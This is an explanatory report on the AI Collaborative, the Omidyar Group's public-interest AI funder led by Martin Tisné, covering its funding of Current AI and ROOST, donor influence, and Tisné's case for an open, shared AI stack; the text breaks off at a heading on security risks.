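# The AI Collaborative: the Omidyar Group's initiative on public-interest AI

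## What is the AI Collaborative, and who runs it?

The AI Collaborative is a philanthropic organisation that funds work on artificial intelligence (AI) in the public interest and brings together people working on it. It belongs to the Omidyar Group, the foundations, investment firms and nonprofits that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam, created. Martin Tisné, a specialist in government transparency and technology policy, has been its chief executive since November 2023. *AI Collaborative* (Civic Tech Field Guide, 2025) lists it as a US non-profit dating from 2023, with an address in Redwood City, California. Its largest known project is Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that began in Paris in February 2025. Tisné founded Current AI and chairs it.

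Public information about the organisation is scarce. The Omidyar Group describes it in one sentence on its website, and most other information comes from biographies of Tisné and press coverage of Current AI.

### Public-interest AI

People use the term "public-interest AI" loosely. In the sense that fits the AI Collaborative's work, it means AI built, governed or funded to serve public needs that the market does not meet, with some public say over the result.

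The organisers of the international AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, explained the worry behind the term in *Public Interest AI*, part of their press kit. They expected AI on its current course to widen inequality between those who control the technology and those who use it. They also expected progress to remain limited to a few private actors, which would put national sovereignty at risk. Tisné, the summit's envoy for the subject, added that the choices AI raises are collective and that society has to remain in control.

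In practice, public-interest AI covers three kinds of work, at least as the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* divides the agenda of Current AI, which the foundation helps to fund. These are opening up valuable local datasets in fields such as healthcare, education and media, promoting open standards and tools, and making AI systems accountable through transparency, auditing and public oversight.

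Kahn (2025), in the Fortune article *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, reported Tisné's view that data, not computing power, is the bottleneck for public goods in AI. Much of the data a developer would need to build a model for cancer research, or for analysing government policy, is not on the internet. Governments hold some of it in forms the public cannot easily use, and they could create other datasets that private firms cannot. If Tisné is right, a funder with far less money than the large AI companies could still make a difference, but the case for philanthropy of this size is weaker if computing power is the tighter constraint.

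Suno Sutra, for example, is a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. According to The Next Web's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026), Current AI worked on it with the Indian government's language unit and made it open source so that others can build on it.

The device fits some parts of the definition better than others. Commercial firms do build multilingual models, so the market does not entirely ignore the world's smaller languages. Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, objects to how they do it. She says that firms add languages to expand their markets, regardless of consent, and that for some Indigenous languages, missionary translations of the Bible become training data before the speakers have agreed to anything. An open device that works offline meets a need that commercial online services do not,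 especially where there is no internet connection. The "public say" is harder to see in the device itself. It depends on a government agency's role and on Current AI's stated practice of building with communities and keeping their data local.

### A member of the Omidyar Group, separate from Omidyar Network

The Omidyar Group defines itself in *Guided by Values, Inspired by Possibility* as a collection of independent organisations. *What We Do* lists sixteen of them, including ordinary foundations, an $850 million venture capital firm (Flourish), a local news organisation in Hawai‘i (Honolulu Civil Beat) and an entertainment studio. Another is "The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest", which is apparently a newer name for the AI Collaborative.

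According to an older Omidyar Group page, the Group provides governance and guidance, helps incubate new work, and offers strategic, communications and policy support, while its member organisations make the grants and investments. There is thus no sign of a common grant budget with a published share for the AI Collaborative. The Omidyar Group, in *Pierre Omidyar*, puts the couple's total giving at more than $4 billion, but that figure does not show how much any one member organisation spends.

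The members are independent in that they run their own operations, but they share founders, and a parent body that provides "governance and guidance" presumably has some influence over them. The extent of its influence over the AI Collaborative is not public.

The Omidyar Group lists the AI Collaborative separately from Omidyar Network, another organisation in the Group, which makes grants and investments in technology policy. Kahn described the AI Collaborative as part of Omidyar Network, but the Group is the better authority on its own membership. The two also have different chief executives. Mike Kubzansky led Omidyar Network in December 2023, when Tisné was already running the AI Collaborative. In *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy*, Pollard (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Michele Jawando would succeed Kubzansky in April 2026.

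The mistake is easy to make. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, has introduced Jawando as chief executive of "Omidyar Group". The AI Collaborative and Omidyar Network also appear to share an office. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists the AI Collaborative at a suite in Redwood City, and the Hewlett Foundation, in *Omidyar Network*, recorded the same suite for Omidyar Network when it made a grant there in 2023. The shared address suggests shared administration, but it does not show that one organisation controls the other.

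### Founding, purpose and name

The date of Tisné's appointment comes from a biography by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank that has published his writing. The Paris Peace Forum's *Martin Tisné*, a biography prepared for its 2023 programme, gives the AI Collaborative's original purpose. It describes an initiative of the Omidyar Group that aims to help regulate AI "based on democratic values and principles" and to ensure that the public has a voice in that regulation. The Omidyar Group used almost the same words in *Initiatives & Grants*, on an earlier version of its website whose copyright notice runs to 2025.

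The Group now describes the AI Collaborative quite differently, as a philanthropic organisation that mobilises attention and money by working with civil society, governments, philanthropy and the private sector. Its goal is to help "build, govern, and advance AI in the public interest".

The largest change is that building now comes first. In 2023 the stated task was to shape the rules for a technology that other people were making. The newer wording also includes making some of that technology, and it covers regulation only under the broader word "govern", which can include voluntary standards and public ownership as well as law. It also names the private sector as a partner. It no longer says that the public should have a say in regulation, only that the work serves the public interest, which an organisation can do without asking the public.

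The two descriptions are too short to support a firm conclusion. The Paris Peace Forum placed Tisné in a session on AI governance whose title ran from public infrastructure to democratic governance, so building things was part of the discussion from the start. Public participation is also still part of the work, since Tisné told Kahn that Current AI would fund public engagement over AI. The wording probably changed because of Current AI. The AI Collaborative had helped set up this partnership, which had companies among its backers and datasets and models among its aims, so a mission confined to regulation no longer described what the Collaborative did. Neither the Group nor Tisné appears to have explained the change, so this is a guess.

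The change of name is also an inference, though a fairly safe one. The Group's earlier site has an "AI Collaborative" and its current site has a Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, but neither has both. The Civic Tech Field Guide, in an entry last modified in July 2026, gives the AI Collaborative's tagline as "Advancing AI in the public interest" and its web address as collaborative.ai, which would suit either name. However, there is no known announcement of a new name, and both the Field Guide and the Groupe d'études géopolitiques use the old one. The Group may have replaced one body with another, but a renaming is the simpler explanation.

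The Group may have raised the organisation's standing at the same time. Its earlier site listed the AI Collaborative under "Initiatives & Grants", next to a $100 million gift to Tufts University and a fellowship at the Santa Fe Institute, while its current site lists it as a member organisation. However, the earlier list also included Honolulu Civil Beat, a news organisation in its own right, so the old heading is weak evidence that the AI Collaborative was once only a programme.

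### Martin Tisné's career

Tisné has spent much of his career setting up bodies that bring together governments, funders and campaigners, which helps explain the AI Collaborative's approach.

*Martin Tisné*, a 2014 speaker biography from OKFestival, credits Tisné with founding the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, a collaborative of the main funders of open government and open data. While there, he co-founded the Open Government Partnership with the Obama White House. Governments that join commit to becoming more transparent and more open to public participation. The partnership had 65 members by 2014, and later biographies put it at more than 70 countries.

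The pattern continued with open data, which is government data published for anyone to reuse. Silicon Flatirons, in *Martin Tisné*, says that Tisné initiated the International Open Data Charter, a set of shared principles, along with a similar charter for the G8 and a commitment by the G20. Each time, the work was to get a few powerful governments to endorse a principle publicly and then give others a way to join. Current AI is organized similarly, with France as the lead government alongside foundations and companies, but unlike a charter, it also has to raise and spend large sums.

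Most of this record comes from generous biographies published by conferences and employers. According to the 2014 text, Tisné co-founded the Open Government Partnership, while the Paris Peace Forum's version says he founded it alongside the White House. The biographies also measure success by the number of countries that joined. That number doesn't show whether those governments became more open as a result, which matters more for judging how well the method might work for AI.

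Tisné's ties to the Omidyars go back to 2012. The Org's *Martin Tisné*, a secondary source, lists him at Omidyar Network from 2012 to 2018 and at Luminate, another member of the Group, from October 2018. *On Trust and Transparency*, by Luminate and Simply Secure, explains that Luminate was formerly Omidyar Network's Governance & Citizen Engagement initiative, for which Tisné had led policy and advocacy strategy. He therefore stayed with the same team when it became a separate organisation, as one of its managing directors, responsible for data and digital rights. The AI Collaborative may also have started as an offshoot of an existing member, but no document confirms this.

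Tisné had worked on AI before 2023. In the television interview *Martin Tisné Discusses Recently Launched Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund*, he spoke about a fund that the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network and LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman had started for research on AI in the public interest. He joined the UK's AI Council, a government advisory body, in 2019. Partnership on AI lists him on its board with the AI Collaborative as his affiliation, alongside people from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Ford Foundation.

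Tisné is the only person whom these sources connect by name with the AI Collaborative. They identify no other staff and no board.

### The $30 million claim

It is unclear how the AI Collaborative was first funded, and the one published account is unreliable. InfluenceWatch's critical profile, *AI Collaborative*, states that the organisation began in December 2023 with a $30 million endowment from Omidyar Network and was part of a Biden White House initiative. The profile cites an Omidyar Network press release of 5 December 2023 for this.

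In that release, Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for a range of outside organisations working on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Some of its investment was to go to private venture capital funds. This funding differs from an endowment, which is capital that one institution keeps and draws on over the years. Neither the AI Collaborative nor Tisné appears in the release. Axios, in *Scoop* (2023), also treated the $30 million as Omidyar Network's own money, intended to broaden participation in debates about AI.

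The AI Collaborative is also not among the philanthropies named in the funders' initiative that Vice President Kamala Harris announced. Omidyar Network described its own spending as part of that initiative the following month. *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative*, from Open Society Foundations, lists the ten philanthropies involved, including Omidyar Network and Democracy Fund, another member of the Omidyar Group.

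InfluenceWatch seems to have mistaken a release about Omidyar Network for one about the AI Collaborative. That would explain several other details in the profile. It credits the AI Collaborative with a partnership with the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a trade union body, but in the release the institute's director welcomed a partnership with Omidyar Network. It also gives the founding date as December 2023, a month after Tisné became chief executive.

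Omidyar Network may still have funded the AI Collaborative, since the release named only some of the recipients and the money could have come at another time. But there is no evidence for the claim of a $30 million endowment, and no other figure is available for the organisation's starting or later budgets.

Its legal form is also unclear. The Group calls it a philanthropic organisation, the Civic Tech Field Guide puts it in a category covering non-profits, charities and foundations, and InfluenceWatch files it under political advocacy. None of these labels identifies a legal entity. This matters in the United States because a tax-exempt foundation must file a public annual return listing its grants, but a limited liability company has no such duty, and a project inside another organisation has its spending recorded in that organisation's accounts. Omidyar money flows through more than one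 of these forms. According to InfluenceWatch, Omidyar Network is a limited liability company with a sister foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund. Unless the Group identifies the entity behind the AI Collaborative, outsiders cannot tell which return, if any, would show what it spends.

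## What has it funded and helped to build?

Outsiders have no tax return to consult, so they have to work out what the AI Collaborative has funded from what its partners and recipients disclose. It is a core partner of Current AI and a founding partner of ROOST, a nonprofit that makes open-source tools for online safety. It has also funded events on public participation in AI, and Tisné sits on the board of Partnership on AI. The only published sums are for Current AI, and they do not include the AI Collaborative's own share.

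### The launch of Current AI

Current AI launched on 11 February 2025, at the Paris summit where Tisné was France's envoy for public-interest AI. The launch announcement, Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists the French government and the AI Collaborative first among the funders. Tisné represented one of these two lead funders and ran the other, and he later became chair of Current AI's board.

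This overlap probably made the partnership easier to set up, since an envoy can reach ministers and the head of a philanthropy can offer money early. But when a government and a private funder create a joint body, each would normally check what the other is getting, and here the same person had a role on both sides. Nothing suggests that France lost or the Omidyars gained by it, but neither the announcement nor Tisné's interview with Kahn explains how he kept the two roles apart.

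Omidyar Network may also have been involved in the preparations. Its entry on the website of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open software and data for development, lists a plan to work with Mozilla, the AI Collaborative and others on principles for public investment in AI. The plan includes helping to inform the setup of an "International Fund for Public AI". That description fits Current AI, but the entry is undated and does not name it.

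Seven organisations joined as "core partners": the AI Collaborative, the French government, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. Another five, including the AI companies Hugging Face and Sakana AI, were "supporters", which Kahn took to mean they had promised less money. Eleven technology executives and investors also signed an open letter backing the project. One was Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart and a member of OpenAI's board.

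The role of the other governments is less clear. The announcement lists eight besides France: Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. (Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) counted eleven governments in all and listed Slovakia instead of Slovenia, but Current AI's own list is the better guide.) The eight committed to supporting the partnership and promoting AI in the public interest, which does not require them to contribute money. The announcement also includes "other leading governments" among the funders, but does not name them or give amounts.

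The backers also had somewhat different hopes for the money. Current AI planned to work on data, openness and accountability, and Tisné told Kahn that it would support small AI models built for specific uses. He argued that such models use less energy and are easier for developers to check for bias. New public datasets would have to be secure and protect people's privacy. In the launch announcement, President Emmanuel Macron put more weight on industry. He expected Current AI to help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe" and to provide access to computing power as well as data, although Tisné had said that computing power was not the bottleneck.

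### The $400 million

The best-known figure about Current AI, its initial $400 million, is a total of pledges. Kahn called it an endowment, which would normally mean capital already set aside, but later accounts, including The Next Web's in July 2026, describe commitments. "Commitments" is the safer term because no report shows that the whole sum has been paid.

Sources also disagree on the currency. The French Foreign Ministry put the initial investment at 400 million euros in a memo on its digital diplomacy, while Current AI and its American funders give the figure in dollars. The dollar figure is more likely to be right because it comes from the organisation that received the pledges.

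Sources also disagree on the currency of France's own contribution. The Next Web put it at €100 million, while the technology news site TechCrunch gave it as $100 million, according to a passage reposted by a forum user, XLE. The Next Web drew on TechCrunch's interview with Bdeir, so the two reports are not independent. Euros seem more likely for a French government payment, but only a French budget document or Current AI's accounts would settle the question. A euro was worth only a few cents more than a dollar in February 2025, so France's share was about a quarter of the total either way.

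The AI Collaborative's share is undisclosed, and nothing published allows even a rough estimate. France's contribution leaves roughly $300 million for six other core partners, five supporters and an unknown number of governments to contribute. The AI Collaborative's prominent place in the announcement might mean that it promised a large part of this, but it might equally reflect its chief executive's role as founder of the new body.

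Current AI also has a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The MacArthur Foundation described this as money the partnership aims to raise, but more recent accounts use the word "mobilise". Funders often count money as mobilised when other organisations spend it themselves on related work, so this target may be easier to reach than one for money that passes through Current AI.

In a July 2025 social media post, Current AI (2025) said it had the backing of over $400 million. A year later, The Next Web reported commitments just above the same figure. Large new pledges may be under negotiation, but the public total barely changed in the first seventeen months, and Current AI would need about $2.1 billion more by early 2030 to reach its target.

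### A chief executive and the first grants

Current AI announced an interim committee in May 2025, three months after the launch. By July 2026, Bdeir was chief executive of Current AI. In *Biography*, she describes a career that began in hardware. She founded littleBits, whose electronic building blocks reached 20,000 schools, and later led AI strategy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Tisné has mostly set up coalitions, while Bdeir has built and sold products, so her appointment suggests that the board wanted Current AI to make things as well as fund them.

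The first grants came in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. The Next Web reported that they totalled $3.2 million and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools for the Amazon that work offline and keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. The Next Web did not name the four organisations or give the size of each grant.

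The African-language grant probably went to the Masakhane African Languages Hub, whose work matches the description. iAfrica reported that the hub had opened a programme to pay for datasets in 50 African languages, including speech-recognition recordings in 18 of them. Google's philanthropic arm, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian governments' development funders were already supporting that programme. If this is the same project, Current AI has added money to work that other large donors had already chosen to fund, which lowers the risk of failure but makes it harder to tell what its own grant achieved.

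Current AI made $3.2 million in grants in its first sixteen months, less than 1% of the $400 million in commitments. Its total spending is higher, since it also has staff and runs its own projects, but those costs are not public. New funders often start slowly, and this one had to find a chief executive first. Even so, this is a small amount of grantmaking for an organisation with commitments on this scale.

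When asked whether such a sum could make a difference, Bdeir replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." This is a reasonable defence of the grants, since a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for a useful dataset in a language that has almost none, and a community may prefer a small project that it controls. The defence is weaker for Current AI as a whole, because its $2.5 billion target and its aim of offering the world a free alternative to commercial AI are both about scale.

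Bdeir also conceded that none of the grantees has fully resolved who owns the data. She sees making them address it as part of the purpose. This is hard for a funder that also promotes openness, because once a dataset is free for anyone to use, the people whose speech or knowledge it contains have little control over what others do with it. The Amazon project deals with this by keeping the data local, which makes it less useful to developers elsewhere.

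### What Current AI has built

When Current AI launched, Kahn described it as a foundation that would make grants. By mid-2026 it was also building products with partners and calling the result a "public option" for AI. The AI Collaborative's mission statement changed in a similar way.

Current AI and Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology division, unveiled the Suno Sutra, the offline device for Indian languages, at the India AI summit in February 2026. It is a reference device, a working design that other manufacturers can copy or adapt, and people use it mainly by speaking. The Tribune's *Digital India Bhashini Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch Vyoma Innovation* covers the next step, a competition for innovators to build on the design. A prototype alone does little for the farmers and other rural users it is meant for, so its value will depend on whether other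 companies and developers take it up.

In early July 2026, Current AI released the Open Source AI Gap Map, an index of AI tools and materials that anyone can use and modify. The first version covers 421 products from 228 organisations in detail: 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects (Willison, 2026, *Open Source AI Gap Map*). The map sorts them by their place in the AI stack, the layers needed to build and use AI, so that funders and developers can see where open alternatives are missing.

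The index has about 24,400 more entries that its makers have not yet categorised, and these get no score until someone has researched them. The detailed part covers less than 2% of the whole, so an apparent gap might only mean that nobody has researched that area. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was more enthusiastic about the underlying data than about the map. Current AI published the data and the scripts that gathered it under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so outsiders can correct the map or make a better one.

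Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot, followed in Geneva the same month. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks, each supplying a part such as safety tools or computing power. It is the first result of AI Potluck, a twelve-month project to make an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components.

Current AI's new chatbot runs on Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Many "open" models come only with their weights, the numbers a trained model uses to produce its answers. The developers of Apertus also published its training data and methods, so outsiders can examine what went into it. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, Current AI chose it after an independent evaluation of the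 available models' data sources, openness, governance and performance across languages.

Alpha Chat also differs from commercial chatbots in that its designers avoided making it seem like a person or encouraging people to keep chatting. Users can see how much time and energy they have used, watch which tools the system is using, and delete all their data with one click. A company that earns more when people stay longer has less reason to make some of these design choices, so they are a better argument for a public alternative than the model alone. Neither EPFL nor The Next Web reports how many people use Alpha Chat or how its answers compare with those of commercial systems.

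Current AI has also agreed with Sakana AI, a Japanese company, to build an open stack for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries that the large models serve badly. Tisné has written at length in favor of a shared stack of this kind.

### ROOST, Connected by Data and Partnership on AI

The AI Collaborative's other known ties are much smaller, and they are of different kinds.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) launched at the Paris summit the day before Current AI. ROOST's *Partnerships* lists the AI Collaborative as one of ten founding partners. Four of the others are companies: Google, OpenAI, the chat service Discord and the games platform Roblox. The list does not show whether the founding partners gave money, staff time or only their names. Three of them, the AI Collaborative, Google and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, also helped to found Current AI as core partners.

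The clearest record of a grant from the AI Collaborative itself comes from Connected by Data, a group that campaigns to give communities a say in how others use data. The group's *Scaling Participatory AI Research and Practice* describes a project that builds on the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS). Participatory AI means involving the people a system affects in designing, governing or checking it. For example, they might help write a local AI policy or audit a system already in use.

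The grant paid for events around the February 2026 summit in India and for help to others holding their own versions during the year. It also covered work on how PAIRS could govern and fund itself in the longer term, and efforts to bring decision-makers to its events. Connected by Data does not state the amount. The grant shows that the AI Collaborative was still funding work on public participation after Current AI launched, even though the Collaborative's newer mission statement does not mention such work.

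Tisné sits on the board of Partnership on AI, but there is no sign that his seat is tied to a grant from the AI Collaborative. An older version of Partnership on AI's governance page lists Luminate, Tisné's previous employer, among the organisation's funders, so the Omidyar Group's link with it involves funding as well as Tisné.

### How much influence do corporate donors have?

Supporters of public-interest AI want to reduce society's dependence on a few large technology companies, but some of those companies help pay for the work. Google is a core partner of Current AI, and both Google and OpenAI are founding partners of ROOST. A donor can benefit without giving orders, because staff may avoid projects that would upset a company they hope will fund them again. The donor also gains a reputation for public spirit, which could help it when governments are considering stricter rules.

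Bdeir answers that Current AI's backers are "funders" and "not investors". As a funder, Google gets no shares or claim on profits, so Current AI doesn't have to earn a return for it. But a funder can attach conditions to a grant or decline to renew it. Google could also gain commercially, since an open dataset of African languages is as available to Google as to anyone else.

How far these risks apply depends on Current AI's rules, and little about them is public. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques calls Current AI an association, while the French Foreign Ministry calls it a foundation. The difference matters because members of a French association usually elect its leaders, so donors may have votes if they are members. The launch announcement does not explain whether core partners get seats on the board, whether they can reserve their money for particular projects, or who approves grants.

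Current AI's choices so far give some indirect evidence against the idea that Google controls its agenda. It built Alpha Chat on Apertus, even though Google publishes its own open-weight models, called Gemma. It has also funded audit tools that people could in principle use against its own donors' products.

Other backers have done better. Apertus comes from Switzerland, one of the country partners. Hugging Face, a supporter, contributed to Alpha Chat, and Sakana AI, another supporter, is now a partner in the Japanese project. There may be good reasons for each choice, since few organisations can do this work and those that believe in it are likely to have signed up early. But Current AI is choosing among its own backers, and it would help to know whether those with an interest in a decision take part in making it.

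Governments also have their own interests. The French Foreign Ministry's priorities for AI diplomacy include promoting French expertise and shaping standards that favour French organisations, according to the same memo that presents Current AI as a result of the summit. France made about a quarter of the commitments, so it may have more influence than any company.

Partnership on AI, by comparison, publishes rules on these points. According to its *Transparency and Governance* page, its main corporate funding counts as a charitable contribution to general running costs, and companies cannot reserve it for particular programmes. Partners contribute to decisions collectively but "never individually dictate" them. The older version of the page adds that the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits.

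These rules make it hard for one company to buy a particular result, but they do less to limit the influence of companies as a group. Partnership on AI's board of seventeen includes people from Amazon, Apple, Capital One, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A rule of equal numbers means that the non-profit side cannot outvote the corporate side if the companies agree. That may be acceptable for an organisation meant to bring companies and their critics together, but it would be harder to justify at Current AI, which is trying to build an alternative to what those companies sell.

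## What does it argue about concentrated power and accountability?

The AI Collaborative has no known position paper on concentrated power or accountability. Its closest thing to a statement of its own is a one-sentence description on each of the Omidyar Group's old and new websites, and neither mentions market concentration, competition law or audits.

The arguments come from Martin Tisné, who leads the AI Collaborative. He makes them most fully in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), an essay published by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques. The Collaborative's funders may not agree with every point.

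### The case for a shared AI stack

Tisné wrote for governments that worry about depending on American and Chinese technology. He starts by dividing the AI stack into four layers. The lowest is infrastructure, meaning chips and the cloud services that run on them. Above it are the models, the data developers use to train and run them, and the applications people use.

He thinks only the United States and China can hope to control all four. Other countries lack the money, and often the energy and expertise. Duplicating everything at home would be wasteful even for those that could afford it.

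Tisné therefore measures "sovereignty" on a scale from fragile to resilient, whereas governments usually take it to mean ownership or control. A country is fragile if a few suppliers can harm it by changing their prices or terms, or by withdrawing a service. It becomes more resilient as more of its stack is open, meaning that anyone may use, study, modify and share the parts.

Governments would then decide which parts they must own, which they can share as open source, and where avoiding foreign dependence is not worth it. A health ministry, for instance, might keep patient records under national control, run a shared open model, and use foreign chips.

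The plan works only if a shared model is good enough. Tisné argues that it usually is, because models are becoming commodities, with several suppliers offering similar quality. He concedes that the most capable models still differ in important ways, but he thinks that for most public uses the value lies in the application and in locally relevant data.

He therefore points to two neglected investments. The first is in methods of sharing personal data safely, which have hardly advanced even though the computing power available at a given price has doubled roughly every two years for a decade. The second is in open source, where large companies pay for the tools they use most, but volunteers maintain many of the less visible components those tools depend on. He names ROOST as one of the few exceptions.

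Tisné calls the result "non-aligned", after the countries that stayed out of both blocs in the Cold War. The term is unrelated to "AI alignment", the effort to make AI do what its designers intend. He believes France, Germany, Nigeria, India and Morocco have more in common with one another on AI than with either superpower. Platforms for working together, such as Current AI, already exist, but he admits that governments still have to find new ways to cooperate.

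That is a large gap in the plan, because any country can use an open stack without paying for it and so has a reason to let the others pay. Brookings, in a paper on middle powers, suggests binding and reciprocal procurement, in which governments give one another's suppliers dependable customers through public purchasing. National ambitions are also an obstacle. George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, wants Britain to have its own AI so that no foreign supplier can cut it off, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*. An open model on British computers would meet part of that concern, since its developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else is running.

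### Why data matters: the breast cancer example

Researchers have made progress in detecting and preventing breast cancer. Tisné argues that to help find a cure, AI models would need records of how patients fared after treatment, and probably genetic data.

Suppose a public research institute had plenty of chips and a good open model. The model could learn from published papers, but these might not explain why, after the same treatment, one patient's tumour returned and another's did not. To study that, the institute would have to link each patient's tumour, genes, treatment and outcome over several years, using records that hospitals hold.

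Patients have reasons to refuse to share their records. Tisné mentions that the information could count against them in insurance rates, mortgage applications and job security. People with a known hereditary risk may have the most to fear, and their records could be among the most useful, so refusals might distort the dataset as well as shrink it. More computing power would not solve this, so the institute would need technical protection, such as training the model inside hospitals so that records never leave, and rules that patients trust.

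The example partly supports Tisné's claim to Kahn in 2025 that data is the bottleneck for public goods in AI. It shows that good data is necessary, but computing power may matter too, since a stronger model might learn more from the same records. Any treatment would also still have to go through laboratory work and clinical trials.

Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher who spoke on the public-interest AI panel at the Paris summit, warns that large technology companies could profit greatly from good health data while the public gains nothing. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Birhane sees this as a weakness of any project that improves data without shifting power. If Tisné is right that data is scarce, the companies with the most computing power may be best able to exploit it once it becomes available. Restricting who may use the data would help, but it would also make the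 data less open.

His preference for smaller models is easier to support. In its collection of findings *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier models within a year. A hospital could therefore run a model close to last year's best on its own equipment.

### Are models becoming commodities?

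In 2025 Tisné told Kahn that the market "could go either way", with power concentrating in a few firms with proprietary models or spreading through open models. A year later he was more confident that models were becoming interchangeable, and business use since then partly supports his view.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the most advanced models. The committees' Republican chairs want to discourage the practice, so they have a reason to emphasise how widespread it is, but the companies supplied specific figures.

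Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of the models summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither company has paid the developers.

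Open models can also do more demanding work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can handle many of the coding and multi-step tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

However, DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system. Buyers of a true commodity can switch suppliers much faster. Tisné warns about lock-in to proprietary products, but a company can evidently become dependent on a free model too.

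Open models also remain behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI has measured the gap several times, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by a British government institute that tests AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

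| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Semafor | August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |

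The methods differ, but open models' general lag behind the frontier was about as long in December 2026 as in October 2025. In May the gap was eight points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

How much open models' lag behind closed ones matters depends on the task. Once an open model summarises support calls well enough, a better closed model adds little, so the commodity argument holds for a growing range of everyday work. But in security work, a lag of several months can decide whether a defender or an attacker finds a software flaw first.

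The table also understates the gap, because leading companies do not release everything they build. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Outsiders cannot tell how far ahead other unreleased models are.

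Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to the power this gives a few companies. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he criticizes private firms for increasingly deciding, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He proposes a shared research effort with enough resources to compete, which would take far more computing power than Tisné's plan for data and smaller models.

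In Tisné's breast cancer example, an open model that is a few months old may not be enough. A hospital can use one to answer patients' routine questions, but researchers looking for a cure would want the strongest model available. If its developer restricts access, better public data will only partly make up for the loss.

### Dependence on chips and Chinese models

Openness also does little about the concentration of hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for the middle powers and all other countries. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. An export ban or a shortage would hurt a country with open models as much as one with closed models,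 except where small models can run on equipment the country already has.

Tisné accepts that some foreign dependence is unavoidable, and he calls data centres necessary but not sufficient. But serving whole populations with shared models would require a great deal of spending on data centres, and in his essay he leaves that spending to others.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a non-aligned stack built from the best parts available in late 2026 would depend on Chinese models as well as American chips. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but warns that using them may still leave a country dependent.

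Users can keep the models they have downloaded, but no one guarantees that they will be able to download the next version. OpenUK, which promotes open technology, compared model weights with software under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share it on the same terms. Model weights have no equivalent, so a company can stop sharing whenever it likes. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

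The committees also found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. To the extent that open models improve this way, their quality depends on the closed companies they are supposed to replace, and the gap between open and closed models could widen if those companies get better at stopping the copying. The Swiss model Apertus, which Current AI chose for its chatbot, avoids dependence on China, but Switzerland would have to keep paying for new versions.

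### The security risks of open release

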